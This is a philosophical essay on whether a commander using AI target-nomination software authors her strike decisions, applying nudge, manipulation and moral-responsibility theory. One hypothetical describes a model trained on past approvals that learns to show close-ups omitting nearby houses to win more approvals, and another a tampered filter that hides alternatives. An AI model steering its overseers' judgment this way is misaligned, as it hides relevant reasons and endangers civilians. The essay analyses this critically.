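Andreas Schmidt defended nudges in *Getting Real on Rationality* (2019) with an ecological account of rationality. On this account, a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably achieves a person's ends, given her psychology and the type of environment she is in. A rational way of deciding can be automatic and ignore relevant information. A commander who starts at the top of the list and stops when her time runs out may therefore be deciding rationally, as long as the order reflects each strike's importance and danger to civilians.

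The shortcut also has to keep working if circumstances change slightly. If the enemy starts parking decoys that the software ranks highly, the commander will choose them out of habit.

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that a shortcut's reliability may depend on how narrowly one describes the environment. Starting at the top of a list may have worked well for the commander across all the ranked lists she has used in her career, less well with lists from this software, and badly with its lists of targets in towns. Schmidt's account can't settle the matter until someone chooses one of these descriptions. The narrowest description for which the army has test results seems the most sensible choice.

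### Easy to resist

Yashar Saghai, in *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), accepts that nudges work mainly through quick, shallow thinking, but he requires that the person be able to resist them easily. Roughly, she must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, and her circumstances must not make either hard.

The commander can reject the truck with one click, but that satisfies only part of the test. She may not notice that a red border is influencing her, and having only fifty seconds makes that influence harder to notice and resist. An officer with an hour could find the same border easy to resist.

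Schmidt and Engelen argue that most nudges are quite resistible because their effects are small. A cafeteria manager would be pleased if moving the apples sold 10 per cent more of them. Small effects are less reassuring in targeting. Suppose that in every hundred nominations, a border leads commanders to approve two they would otherwise have rejected. That effect is small, but at a thousand nominations a day it would cause 20 extra strikes, and nobody could tell which ones they were.

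### The thirst drug

Douglas's main objection is that Schmidt's and Levy's defences would also excuse interventions that almost nobody thinks treat people as rational. In his example, the staff of a prison cafeteria want prisoners to drink more water, so they spray the air with a hormone that causes thirst. The prisoners know about the spray but have nowhere else to eat.

Thirst generally leads people to drink when they need to, so the drug works through a process that Schmidt would probably count as rational. It also brings the prisoners' behaviour closer to their own goal of staying healthy. So on Schmidt's account, the drug neither exploits irrationality nor makes the prisoners less rational.

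To extend the argument to Levy, Douglas first asks whether people recognise nudges as recommendations. Someone who takes every receipt on the pavement as a hint to visit the shop perceives recommendations but does not recognise them. This is true even on the rare occasion when somebody did drop a receipt as a hint, because recognising a recommendation requires being sensitive to whether anyone has made one.

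Douglas cites a 2016 experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues, who displayed healthy food prominently at a railway station. The display worked equally well whether or not they disclosed their purpose. This counts against Levy's suggestion, because shoppers who were responding to a recommendation should have cared why the food was there. It also counts against Bovens's expectation that nudges work better when their purpose is hidden.

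Levy could say instead that a nudge gives people a reason if their response to it tracks reasons they actually have. But the drug could pass that test too, if it worked better on prisoners who were more dehydrated. On Douglas's argument, defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference between the drug and the nudge or accept that spraying prisoners sometimes treats them as rational.

Suppose, in a military version of the example, a drug in the command post made the commander feel more alarm at images of real launchers than at images of farm trucks. Her approvals would become more accurate. But if she approved the truck because she felt alarmed, she would have little to tell the man whose sister died in the warehouse, and little that she could check herself. This suggests that to be the author of the decision, she needs to be able to say what moved her and to question it. She can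 do that with a confidence score if she knows how accurate such scores have been, and with a red border if she knows what it marks.

### Guiding oneself under the influence

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, analyses nudges as features that let people use shortcuts they are already inclined to use. One such shortcut is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. On Parmer's account, a person guides herself only if she reasons well. She can reason well while using a shortcut if it is a good rule for the situation and she can abandon it when she sees a better way to decide.

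From this Parmer derives three requirements for responsible nudges. The commander's list would meet them if:

- satisficing is a good way to choose from it;
- she applies her own standard of what is good enough;
- her reasons for deciding differently can actually stop her from taking the first acceptable target.

The last requirement covers reasons that outweigh the shortcut, such as a scout's report that the truck carries pipes, and reasons to disregard it altogether, such as learning that the software sorted the list by time of detection. As far as Parmer knows, nobody has directly tested whether people's contrary reasons interrupt a nudge in this way.

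Even a nudge that meets all three requirements can serve someone else's purpose. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks near the entrance. Customers take the first ones they find acceptable, although there are better snacks at the same price by the tills. Their reasoning is sound, and the grocer relies on it. An officer who wanted more strikes could likewise put merely acceptable targets at the top of the list and rely on the commander to reason sensibly and approve them.

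### Rank, score, border and filter

Whether a feature of the screen can inform the commander depends partly on whether it is evidence. If F is the feature, its value as evidence that the truck is hostile is

L = P(F if the truck is hostile) / P(F if the truck is harmless)

If L is 1, the feature should not change the commander's opinion. For example, the software might draw a red border around every nomination that scores at least 0.85. The commander can see that the truck scores 0.90. All nominations with that score have a border, whether they are hostile or harmless, so once she has read the score, L is 1 / 1 = 1. If the border makes her more confident, she is counting the score twice. But if an analyst added the border after checking the label, the border would carry evidence that the score did not.

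A border can also help the commander reason without adding evidence. Bovens accepts that an advertisement still aims at an autonomous decision if it makes an existing reason more salient without adding information. A red border around the estimate of two civilian casualties would direct the commander's attention to a reason she has a duty to weigh. The same border around the whole nomination would favour that option without directing her to any reason for or against it.

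A commander can safely take a confidence score at face value only if it is calibrated. Suppose labels that score 0.90 are right 70 per cent of the time, and labels that score 0.60 are right only 40 per cent of the time. The score is still a reason to trust one label more than another. But a commander who approves a nomination at 0.60 because she thinks its label is probably right is mistaken, since the label is probably wrong.

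The truck's rank gives the commander a reason to choose it only if the ranking is based on relevant factors and she accepts how the rule combines them. The ranking in the example is based on relevant factors. But if she would have given each civilian enough weight to put the radar post ahead of the truck, the truck's rank depends on a weighting she would reject.

The filter is harder to fit into this dispute, because it can mislead the commander without interfering with how she thinks. Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, imagines a choice with two relevant pieces of evidence. Either alone would favour option A, but together they favour B. Someone who passes on only one deceives the chooser without subverting her deliberation. Suppose rockets left the warehouse yard at nine and the truck first arrived at eleven. If the commander sees only the report of the launch,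 she may conclude, with no error in her reasoning, that the truck fired the rockets.

Keeling was answering an earlier paper by Levy about nudges that make people more receptive to evidence. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy agreed that nudges can deceive and threaten autonomy even when they do not bypass reasoning, but replied that arguments can too. This is a fair defence against the charge that nudges are specially suspect. It does not support the claim that the commander is the author of the decision, because her critics can say the same about a misleading briefing. Either way, she has not judged the main reasons for and against the strike, because she did not know that the truck arrived two hours after the launch.

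### Whose autonomy is at stake

Many people think a diner is entitled to eat badly, and part of the objection to nudging depends on that entitlement. Hausman and Welch, for instance, worry that nudges may be inconsistent with the respect a representative government owes its citizens. The commander has no such complaint, because she has no personal right to choose whom to kill. A display that steers her away from bombing a family does not wrong her.

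The concern about control over deliberation does carry over, and it is more serious for the commander because she owes her judgment to other people. A shopper can agree to be nudged, but even if the commander is happy for the software to steer her, her agreement does not release her from her duty to the people in the warehouse. The fact that she could easily have resisted also does little to help them if nothing prompted her to.

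Schmidt's account also needs a change. Schmidt judges a shortcut by how well it serves the person's own ends, and the commander's may include finishing the list on time and pleasing the officer who set the quota. Approving targets from the top of the list could fully serve both. For an officeholder, the account should instead use the ends of the office, which here include defeating the enemy lawfully and sparing civilians where possible.

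An English court applied a similar idea to a minister in 1970. A company called Lavender (unrelated to the Israeli system) wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The minister of housing refused permission because his policy was to allow such work only if the minister of agriculture did not object. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let another minister make a decision that the law gave to him. He could give the objection great weight, but he had to make the decision himself. The ruling did not depend on whether he minded his colleague's influence.

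The standard for officeholders should be one they can meet. Schubert (2015) complains that most advocates and critics of nudging rely on ideas of autonomy that do not fit people with limited attention and willpower. If the commander had to deliberate fully about everything that influenced her, hardly any wartime decision would count as her own, including those she made with a good human staff. A more reasonable standard is that she considers the main reasons for and against each strike and would decide differently if they changed enough.

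### What would settle it

For most features of the screen, an experiment could help settle whether they inform the commander's reasoning or bypass it. Researchers could show trained officers the same nomination with and without a red border. If the border raised the approval rate, that alone would not prove bypassing, because the officers might have taken the border as a recommendation. The researchers would also have to vary what the officers believe about the border. The approval rates in this table are invented.

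| What officers believe about the border | No border | With border, if it informs | With border, if it bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst adds it after checking the label | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| The software adds it at random | 60% | 60% | 75% |

Officers who treat the border as evidence should ignore it once they know it is random. If they still approve 75 per cent of nominations with a random border, it is influencing them in a way that does not depend on their reasons. The result could easily fall in between. An approval rate of 67 per cent would suggest that roughly half of the effect bypasses reasoning, though it would not show which approvals the border had caused.

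The researchers could then give some officers the scout's report that the load is pipes. This would address the question Parmer found untested. If the border still increased approvals among officers who had read and believed the report, their reason not to approve would not have been enough to stop the border from influencing them.

Similar experiments could test the other features. To test the rank, researchers could shuffle the list and tell the officers that the order was random. To test the score, they could tell the officers that labels scored at 0.90 had been right only six times in ten in towns, and see whether approvals fell accordingly.

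Testing the filter's effect requires a different experiment, because officers can reason well about whichever targets it passes on to them. Researchers could give one group of officers the twelve nominations and another group all 400 detections, with enough time to go through them. If most of the second group chose to strike the fuel depot outside the town and spare the truck, the filter would have made a large difference to the decision, however carefully the first group had reasoned.

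## Whether framing can be neutral, and whether it can manipulate without a manipulator

Critics say that other people and their software settle most of the reasons before the commander looks at her list. But every list has to put something first. If any ordering would influence her, objecting to this one may amount to objecting to all lists, including those that human staffs have always written. It is also possible that nobody meant the ordering to influence her, which would make it harder to say that anyone manipulated her.

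### The argument that framing is unavoidable

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) replies to critics who think nudges threaten human agency. Every shop displays some products first, he says, and every menu must put each dish somewhere. Television viewers are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, although changing the channel takes almost no effort. People always choose within some arrangement, so he concludes that choice architecture "cannot be wished away".

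Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, point out that Sunstein and Thaler conflate several claims. Influence is unavoidable, but it need not involve deliberately steering people. A cafeteria manager who lays out the food without thinking about how the layout affects her customers still influences what they eat, though she is not trying to get them to eat anything in particular.

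The argument also applies to less of the commander's screen than it first seems to. Every list has a first item, and any system that doesn't show her everything needs a cut-off. But designers can leave out a red border, and they don't have to preselect a guided bomb. Instead of preselecting "approve", they could leave both buttons unselected until she picks one, which Sunstein calls active choosing.

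Many people seem to prefer active choosing when a decision is serious. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans about eight nudges. Six won a majority in both countries. The other two were opt-out defaults, and each won over 60 per cent support among Swedes. Among Americans, 42.9 per cent supported automatic enrolment as an organ donor, and 45.7 per cent supported an automatic charge to offset the emissions from a flight. Sunstein's explanation is that people don't want anyone to use their inertia against them when a decision is morally sensitive or expensive. He admits that a survey can't settle an ethical question, but a default in favour of killing someone is surely harder to defend than either of these.

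### Deliberate and accidental framing

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that framing would affect people's choices even if nobody designed it, and that shaping choices is permissible when it is unavoidable. But in a passage that Collins quotes, they say calculated shaping still "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if an accidental arrangement would have affected people just as strongly. Similarly, they say a speaker may win people over with a soft smile instead of a sound argument, but trying to persuade people with facts is still very different from trying to exploit their inattention.

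Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, says critics object to substituting the designer's judgment for the chooser's. An officer who lists the truck third to get it approved has partly replaced the commander's judgment with his own, but nobody has done so if the database just happened to return it third.

Schmidt and Engelen reply that people often face a choice between different kinds of intentional design, because companies already arrange most shops and websites on purpose. This is even more true of target lists, which exist only because someone built the software or wrote the list.

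Ivanković and Moles think that knowledge can remove most of the moral difference between deliberate and accidental framing. Their example is Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can predict fairly well what her customers will eat under any layout, including the one she inherited. A customer complains that she is manipulating him. She answers that she had to pick some layout and would have known the effects of any she picked. After protests, her employer sacks her, and the remaining staff accidentally recreate almost the same layout. Her successor, James, knows its effects just as well and leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has equal reason to complain about James and Carolyn.

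They distinguish control over an arrangement from control over its effects. Anyone who can move the food controls the arrangement, but controlling the effects also requires predicting what customers will do. Naïve Bill, a beginner, knows the effects of just one layout. If he uses it, customers can fairly complain, because he could have chosen a layout whose effects he did not know.

Suppose the developers of the commander's software test it and find that officers approve 60 per cent of nominations placed in the top four and 50 per cent of the same nominations placed lower down. From then on, the developers cannot treat the order as an accident, even if they change nothing. They are partly excused because they have to use some order, but now that they know its effect, they are answerable for the one they leave in place. Ivanković and Moles apply the same reasoning to a manager who gives the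 best spot to iron-supplemented food. The food would help most customers but could seriously harm the few with a disorder that makes iron build up in the body, and she is accountable for that harm even if she foresaw it without intending it.

A developer who merely foresees that more trucks will be approved may still seem better than one who wants that result. Ivanković and Moles think this difference matters less the more certain the effect is, though they don't say how much less.

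### Five ways to arrange the list

The table shows what would happen if the developers replaced the ranking rule with one of five simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Influence it removes | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical by type of target | Anyone's view of which targets matter most | Radar posts come before trucks every night |
| Random | Any lasting advantage for one type of target | Whatever comes first tonight still gets more attention |
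| By time of detection, oldest first | Judgments about value and risk | The drone's route affects what comes first |
| By threat | Accidents of spelling and timing | Someone's estimate of the threat, with no weight for civilians |
| Unranked, as markers on a map | First and last place | The map's starting point and zoom affect what she notices |

Ordering by threat, which may look like the obvious choice for an army, amounts to using the original rule, R = V − wH, with w set to zero. The truck then scores 8 and the radar post 6, however many people are in the warehouse.

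Listing targets in random order redistributes the influence of position but doesn't remove it. With the developers' figures, the top four places produce 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 extra approvals per list, or four extra strikes in every ten lists. Shuffling changes which targets those strikes hit, and it could put a launcher that is about to fire in twelfth place.

Some American states rotate the order of candidates' names from one ballot to the next, so that each candidate comes first equally often. This works because thousands of people vote in the same election, whereas one commander sees one list. An army could imitate this by giving two officers the list in opposite orders and having them discuss any target they disagree on.

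Ivanković and Moles raise a different problem with randomising. If a layout is truly random, nobody can veto a harmful one. But someone who rules out harmful layouts is designing again, and might as well rule out useless ones too.

None of the five arrangements changes which targets are on the list, or their labels, scores and casualty estimates. The filter determines which targets are listed, and no setting of it is neutral either. Suppose a lower threshold would let through thirty nominations instead of twelve. The fuel depot might then appear, but the commander would have twenty seconds for each nomination instead of fifty. With no threshold, she would get all 400 detections and 1.5 seconds for each.

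### What unavoidable influence does and does not excuse

In her article for the Lieber Institute, Greipl criticises scientists and business leaders who claim that algorithms can free military decisions from human bias. She says that nothing in the relation between people and decision-support software is neutral. She is right if "neutral" means free of influence, but the word can also mean not favouring one side. Sunstein, for example, thinks designers can at least aim to be neutral among religions and political views. An army could test a target list for this kind of neutrality by changing only a neighbourhood's religion in the data and seeing whether the targets' ranking changed.

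So no order is free of influence, but some orders are easier to defend than others. An officer could justify listing the truck before the radar post on the grounds that the truck is about to fire, but it would be absurd to justify the opposite order on the grounds that R comes before T alphabetically. Ivanković and Moles say that their argument does not tell designers which way to steer people. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, accepts that people can reasonably object to particular nudges, though not to nudging in general.

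The argument also doesn't show that the commander is the author of the decision. It defends designers against the complaint that they influenced her at all. They may have done nothing wrong in choosing the order in which targets were listed, but that order may still have determined which targets she judged and which she barely read.

If the commander's critics claim that she only ratifies a decision whenever someone else's arrangement of the options has influenced her, they imply that nobody has ever chosen anything. They can avoid this by claiming that some lists settle much more of the decision than others. A list that puts imminent attacks first at her request settles less than one that ranks targets by a hidden weight for civilian lives.

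### What counts as manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have ideal settings. On his account, to manipulate someone is to try to move her levers away from the settings the manipulator thinks are ideal for her. Someone who makes a friend angry about what he considers a real insult is not manipulating her, but he would be if he thought she had nothing to be angry about. Manipulation so defined depends on what the influencer is trying to do, so nobody can manipulate by accident.

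Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) emphasise secrecy in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Targeting suggests that someone has a purpose, so accidental influence probably doesn't qualify under this definition either.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. A man can see that his mother is trying to make him feel guilty and still give in. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants to affect what someone does but doesn't care whether his method shows her the reasons for doing it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later called this indifference, because "careless" made people think of someone lazy, and many manipulators plan carefully. He compares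 manipulators to people who share fake news to show that they belong to a group. These people may not want anyone to believe something false, but they don't choose the story for its truth.

Suppose a counter in the corner of the commander's screen reads "9 of 12 still to approve", and everyone knows that the army put it there to speed up approvals. Susser and colleagues would probably not call this manipulation, because nothing about it is covert. Klenk would, because the army chose the counter for its effect on her rather than to inform her about the targets.

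In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors consider three responses to the question of whether machines can manipulate. Philosophers could adjust existing accounts of manipulation to cover machines. They could say that it hardly matters whether a machine literally manipulates, as long as we can group it with human manipulators when that is useful. Or they could decide that the ordinary concept is flawed and needs revising.

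### A designer, a model and a sorting error

Suppose first that a designer wants commanders to approve more strikes. He finds that they approve more readily when the first few nominations are easy, so he puts easy ones at the top to get the commander into the habit of approving before she reaches the truck.

Now suppose nobody has this aim, but the army trains a model on records of past approvals and uses it to choose how to present each nomination. The records cover 1,000 similar nominations. For half of them, commanders saw a close-up of the target and approved 400 out of 500. For the other half, they saw a wider image that included nearby houses and approved 300 out of 500. The model learns that close-ups are approved more often and always uses them. The next 1,000 nominations then produce about 800 approvals instead of 700. The extra 100 approvals come from leaving the houses out of the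 image, though no human decided to leave them out.

In a third case, a programmer accidentally stores the priority scores as text. The computer then compares them one character at a time, as it would words, so the descending order is 7, 6, 12. The truck, which scores 7, moves above an ammunition store that scores 12.

| Case | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer who wants more approvals | Manipulation, if he thinks habit is a bad reason to approve | Manipulation, if he hides what he is doing | Manipulation |
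| Model trained on approvals | Not manipulation | Unclear | Manipulation, if training gives the model an aim |
| Sorting error | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

For Noggle, whether the designer manipulates the commander depends on what the designer believes, even though the commander would see the same screen either way. If the designer sincerely thinks that a commander who has approved three easy targets ought to feel more confident about the fourth, he is mistaken but not manipulative.

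The model is the hardest case. It exploits people's tendency to neglect what an image leaves out, and the commander does not know this, but it is doubtful that anyone is targeting her. A Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, focuses on influence that is not accidental, and mentions recommender systems and generative AI. The close-ups fit that description because the model uses them on the basis of past approvals, and would have used the wider images if those had done better. Its influence is much less like an accident than the sorting error is, even if the model has no intentions. Calling it manipulative therefore seems reasonable on Klenk's account, though someone who thinks that only a mind can have an aim will disagree.

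Past approvals can also reflect good judgment. If earlier commanders regularly refused targets near schools, a model trained on their decisions may rank such targets low, and so indirectly reflect their reasons. But the records mix those reasons with everything else that affected the commanders. Suppose the sorting error put trucks in the top four places for a month and radar posts lower down. At the approval rates in the developers' test, commanders would approve 60 per cent of the trucks and 50 per cent of equally good radar posts. A model trained on that month's records would learn that trucks are approved more often and put them at the top. The next month's records would seem to confirm that ranking. Even if the programmer fixed the sorting error, the model would still favour trucks.

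One case can also turn into another. If an officer discovers the sorting error and keeps quiet because approvals have gone up, he is like James in the cafeteria, except that he wants the effect as well as foreseeing it. From then on, someone is deliberately influencing the commander, even though the code has not changed.

### Whether the label matters for authorship

A commander can be steered even if nobody has manipulated her. Suppose a truck would appear in the same place on her list of targets whether a designer put it there deliberately or a sorting error put it there by accident, and in both cases she approves it because of that position. She has judged the truck no more carefully in one case than in the other. If authorship depends on whether the decision expresses her own judgment of the reasons, she is no more the author when the placement is accidental than when it is manipulative.

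Derk Pereboom makes a similar point in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He imagines neuroscientists who control a man called Plum so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit murder. Most people think Plum is not responsible. Pereboom then replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and has the same effects, and argues that this makes Plum no more responsible. The example suggests that if an influence removes someone's authorship of a decision, it does so whether or not anyone is directing it. It does not show that the commander lacks authorship, because she keeps far more control over her reasoning than Plum does.

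Manipulation can also leave authorship intact. Suppose the designer who wants more approvals finds that the best way to get them is to give commanders clear images, honest casualty estimates and any conflicting reports. He does this only because it works, and would switch to misleading close-ups if they worked better. On Klenk's account he seems to be manipulating the commander, since he doesn't care whether she sees the reasons. But she does see them, and she can judge the truck as well as if he had been trying to help.

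The label matters more when we ask who else is responsible. If the designer got the commander to approve a strike he wanted, he has a claim to be one of its authors, whereas the programmer who made the sorting error only caused part of what happened. People seem to draw this distinction when they assign blame. *Manipulating Morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) reported that people blame a wrongdoer less if someone else intended him to do what he did, because they then see that other person as controlling him. An inquiry might likewise blame a commander less if it found that a designer had set out to get the truck approved. It would have less reason to do so if it were judging how carefully she had looked.

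Deliberate steering is also harder for her to escape over time. If she learns about the sorting error, she can allow for it, and it will stay the same. If she learns to distrust close-ups and starts refusing them, a designer who wants approvals will look for another presentation that works, and continued training on her decisions will push a model toward one too. Her objections then change how the software presents the next target, and may have less and less effect on how many she approves. Steering that adapts to her refusals, whether through a designer or a model, therefore leaves her decisions less reasons-responsive than a fixed error of the same size would.

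## Whether a choice needs alternatives

The commander can allow for a ranking or a red border once she knows how it affects her, but she cannot choose a fuel depot that a filter has left off her list. Whether this makes the strike on the truck any less her decision depends on whether people need alternatives to be the authors of what they do. Philosophers have mostly discussed a closely related question, whether someone can be morally responsible for an action she could not have avoided.

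### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle of alternate possibilities, which almost everyone had taken for granted. It holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently.

In an early example of Frankfurt's, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but it plays no part in what he does, because he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A defender of the principle can object that Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so he did have an alternative.

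To meet this objection, Frankfurt changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unnecessarily. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on anything else, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain to make him decide as Black wishes. Jones decides on that action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be odd to excuse him, since he acted just as he would have without Black. In a footnote, Frankfurt adds that a machine programmed to do the same job could replace Black.

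Frankfurt argued that "I couldn't have done otherwise" excuses people only when it helps explain why they acted. He therefore proposed a different principle, under which a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

### A targeting program that never has to act

In a military version, the commander has one aircraft and three possible targets: the truck, the radar post and the fuel depot outside the town. Someone who wants the truck destroyed has tampered with her software. He knows she always zooms in on a target just before she chooses it. If she zoomed in on the radar post or the depot, a hidden routine would remove it from the screen and report that the drone had lost sight of it.

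The commander compares all three. Striking the depot would endanger nobody, but it would not stop the rockets already loaded on the truck, which seem about to be fired. She zooms in on the truck and approves the strike, and the hidden routine never runs.

She could not have struck either of the other targets. But she considered both, and she could tell the man whose sister died in the warehouse why she rejected them. Her choice expresses her own judgment of the reasons, so she is its author. The case is not quite as strict as Frankfurt's, because she could still have refused to strike anything. But it suggests that she can be the author of her choice among targets even if she could not have chosen a different one.

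### Filters that do act

Most real filters remove options before the commander looks, rather than acting only when needed. Talbert calls this the triage trap. These filters therefore also affect which reasons she considers. Frankfurt's reasoning suggests testing such cases by asking whether what happened, or why it happened, would have been different without whatever closed off the alternatives.

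| What the filter removed | Would she have struck something else without it? | Would she have weighed different reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the hidden routine never ran | No | No |
| Six duplicate detections of the truck | No | No |
| A depot she would have considered and rejected | No | Yes |
| A depot she would have chosen | Yes | Yes |

The depot's existence is relevant to whether she should strike the truck. Two civilian deaths may be acceptable if there is no other way to stop the rockets, but unacceptable if there is. The First Additional Protocol makes a similar comparison a legal duty. An attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. She cannot make that comparison by studying only the truck, however carefully.

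The third row is less obvious, because the filter makes no difference to which target she strikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses a similar example from John Locke. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes and gladly stays. Locke says he stays voluntarily, although he could not have left. But the man can think about leaving and prefer to stay, whereas the commander can't prefer the truck to a depot she has never heard of. Even if she would have rejected the depot, her decision expresses no judgment about it.

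In the fourth row, the filter leads her to strike the truck when she would otherwise have struck the depot. Frankfurt's replacement principle still doesn't excuse her. She did not strike the truck *only* because she could not have chosen the depot, since she also wanted to stop the rockets. If she has an excuse, it is that she didn't know about the depot.

### The dilemma objection

Black can hold back only if he can tell what Jones is about to do. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he makes one of the two choices. Robert Kane and David Widerker argued that relying on a sign like this creates a dilemma.

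If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something has determined his decision before he makes it, and people who think responsibility requires an undetermined choice will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, Jones might still decide otherwise after Black has chosen not to interfere, so he has an alternative. Either way, Frankfurt has not described someone who is clearly both responsible and without alternatives.

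The tampered software has the same weakness. If the commander approves the truck 98 times out of 100 after zooming in on it, the other two times she will choose something else, and it will be too late for the hidden routine to intervene.

Derk Pereboom replied with a case that doesn't need a sign of this kind. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with enough force, which might or might not happen, and even then he might cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if it detected such a reason. No such reason occurs to him, so the device does nothing, and he cheats on his own. Nothing determines his decision in advance, yet he could not have decided otherwise, because the thought that might have changed his mind would have triggered the device.

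Widerker and others were not persuaded. One possible objection is that Joe could at least have had the moral thought. Philosophers call such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom", and Frankfurt's defenders say they are too slight to matter. If Joe had had the thought, the device would have taken over, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled by it could make him responsible for cheating. Kadri Vihvelin agrees with Frankfurt that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. But she argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that anyone who gives up the principle because of stories like Frankfurt's has been misled by a bad argument.

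The commander's case does not depend on whether responsibility requires alternatives, because she has one, which is to refuse to strike the truck. But not every alternative seems relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who steals a colleague's lunch. He could have whistled instead, but that is hardly what makes him responsible for the theft. Michael McKenna considered a stricter principle, which he ultimately rejected too. It requires an alternative that was within the person's control, morally less bad, and reasonable for her to consider given how things looked to her.

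Refusing to strike the truck could meet all three conditions. Striking the depot meets only one, being less bad, because she could not select the depot and had no reason to think of it. So both sides can hold her responsible for approving the strike instead of refusing it, but not for preferring the truck to the depot.

### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza accept that responsibility doesn't require alternatives and argue that it requires guidance control instead. They distinguish this from regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. In their example, Sally is having a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, as her instructor wants. If she had tried to go any other way, he would have turned the car to the right himself. Sally guides the car even though she can't make it go anywhere else.

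On their account, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. They use "mechanism" to mean the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. A moderately responsive mechanism must be both receptive to reasons and reactive to them.

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, including some moral ones. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, break the requirement into two parts:

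1. There are possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism is at work, and she recognises that reason.
2. Those situations form an understandable pattern.

Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. He passes the first part. But if he would not have seen $6 million as too much, his pattern of recognition makes no sense, and he fails the second part. Similarly, a commander who recognises that ten expected civilian deaths are too many to justify striking a truck, but sees nothing wrong with twelve, is not regularly receptive to reasons.

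Reactivity is the capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice. Fischer and Ravizza ask for much less here. They require only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. They think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one reason, it can react to any.

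Critics have often attacked this claim. Alfred Mele's example is Fred, whose fear of going outside has kept him at home for ten years, though he would leave if the house were on fire. Because he would leave in a fire, Fred counts as reactive, so the theory holds him responsible for staying in. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) says he is open to a stricter requirement. The commander's case supports one. If she would reject a nomination only if she discovered that the target was her own headquarters, she would pass the weak test, but her approvals would not be responsive to reasons about civilians.

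The mechanism must also be the person's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. This has three conditions, which Fischer restates in his 2006 reply:

- She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices make a difference in the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target for blame, gratitude and similar attitudes.
- These beliefs about herself are based on the evidence in an appropriate way.

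Fischer and Ravizza added the ownership requirement to deal with manipulation. The philosopher Nicole Vincent explains that, on their account, people must take responsibility for an implanted mechanism before they can be responsible for the actions it produces. Fischer is willing to drop the condition that people must believe they can deserve blame, because otherwise someone who was normal in every other way could escape responsibility just by becoming convinced that nobody deserves it.

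### A school that never appears on the screen

Suppose the commander has rejected every nomination she has seen with a school nearby. Tonight, families are sleeping in a school thirty metres from the warehouse. The software's map doesn't include schools, so the school doesn't appear on her screen, and she approves the strike.

She seems to have guidance control. Her deliberation is receptive to reasons in an understandable pattern, since she rejects targets near schools when she sees them. It is also reactive to them, because she acts on those reasons, and she has long accepted responsibility for how she deliberates. But this doesn't help the families, because she could not have recognised the reason that should have stopped her.

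Todd and Tognazzini found the same gap in the theory with a different example. A man called Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but for some reason he cannot see yours that way. His mechanism is receptive to so many other reasons that it may well pass the test. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

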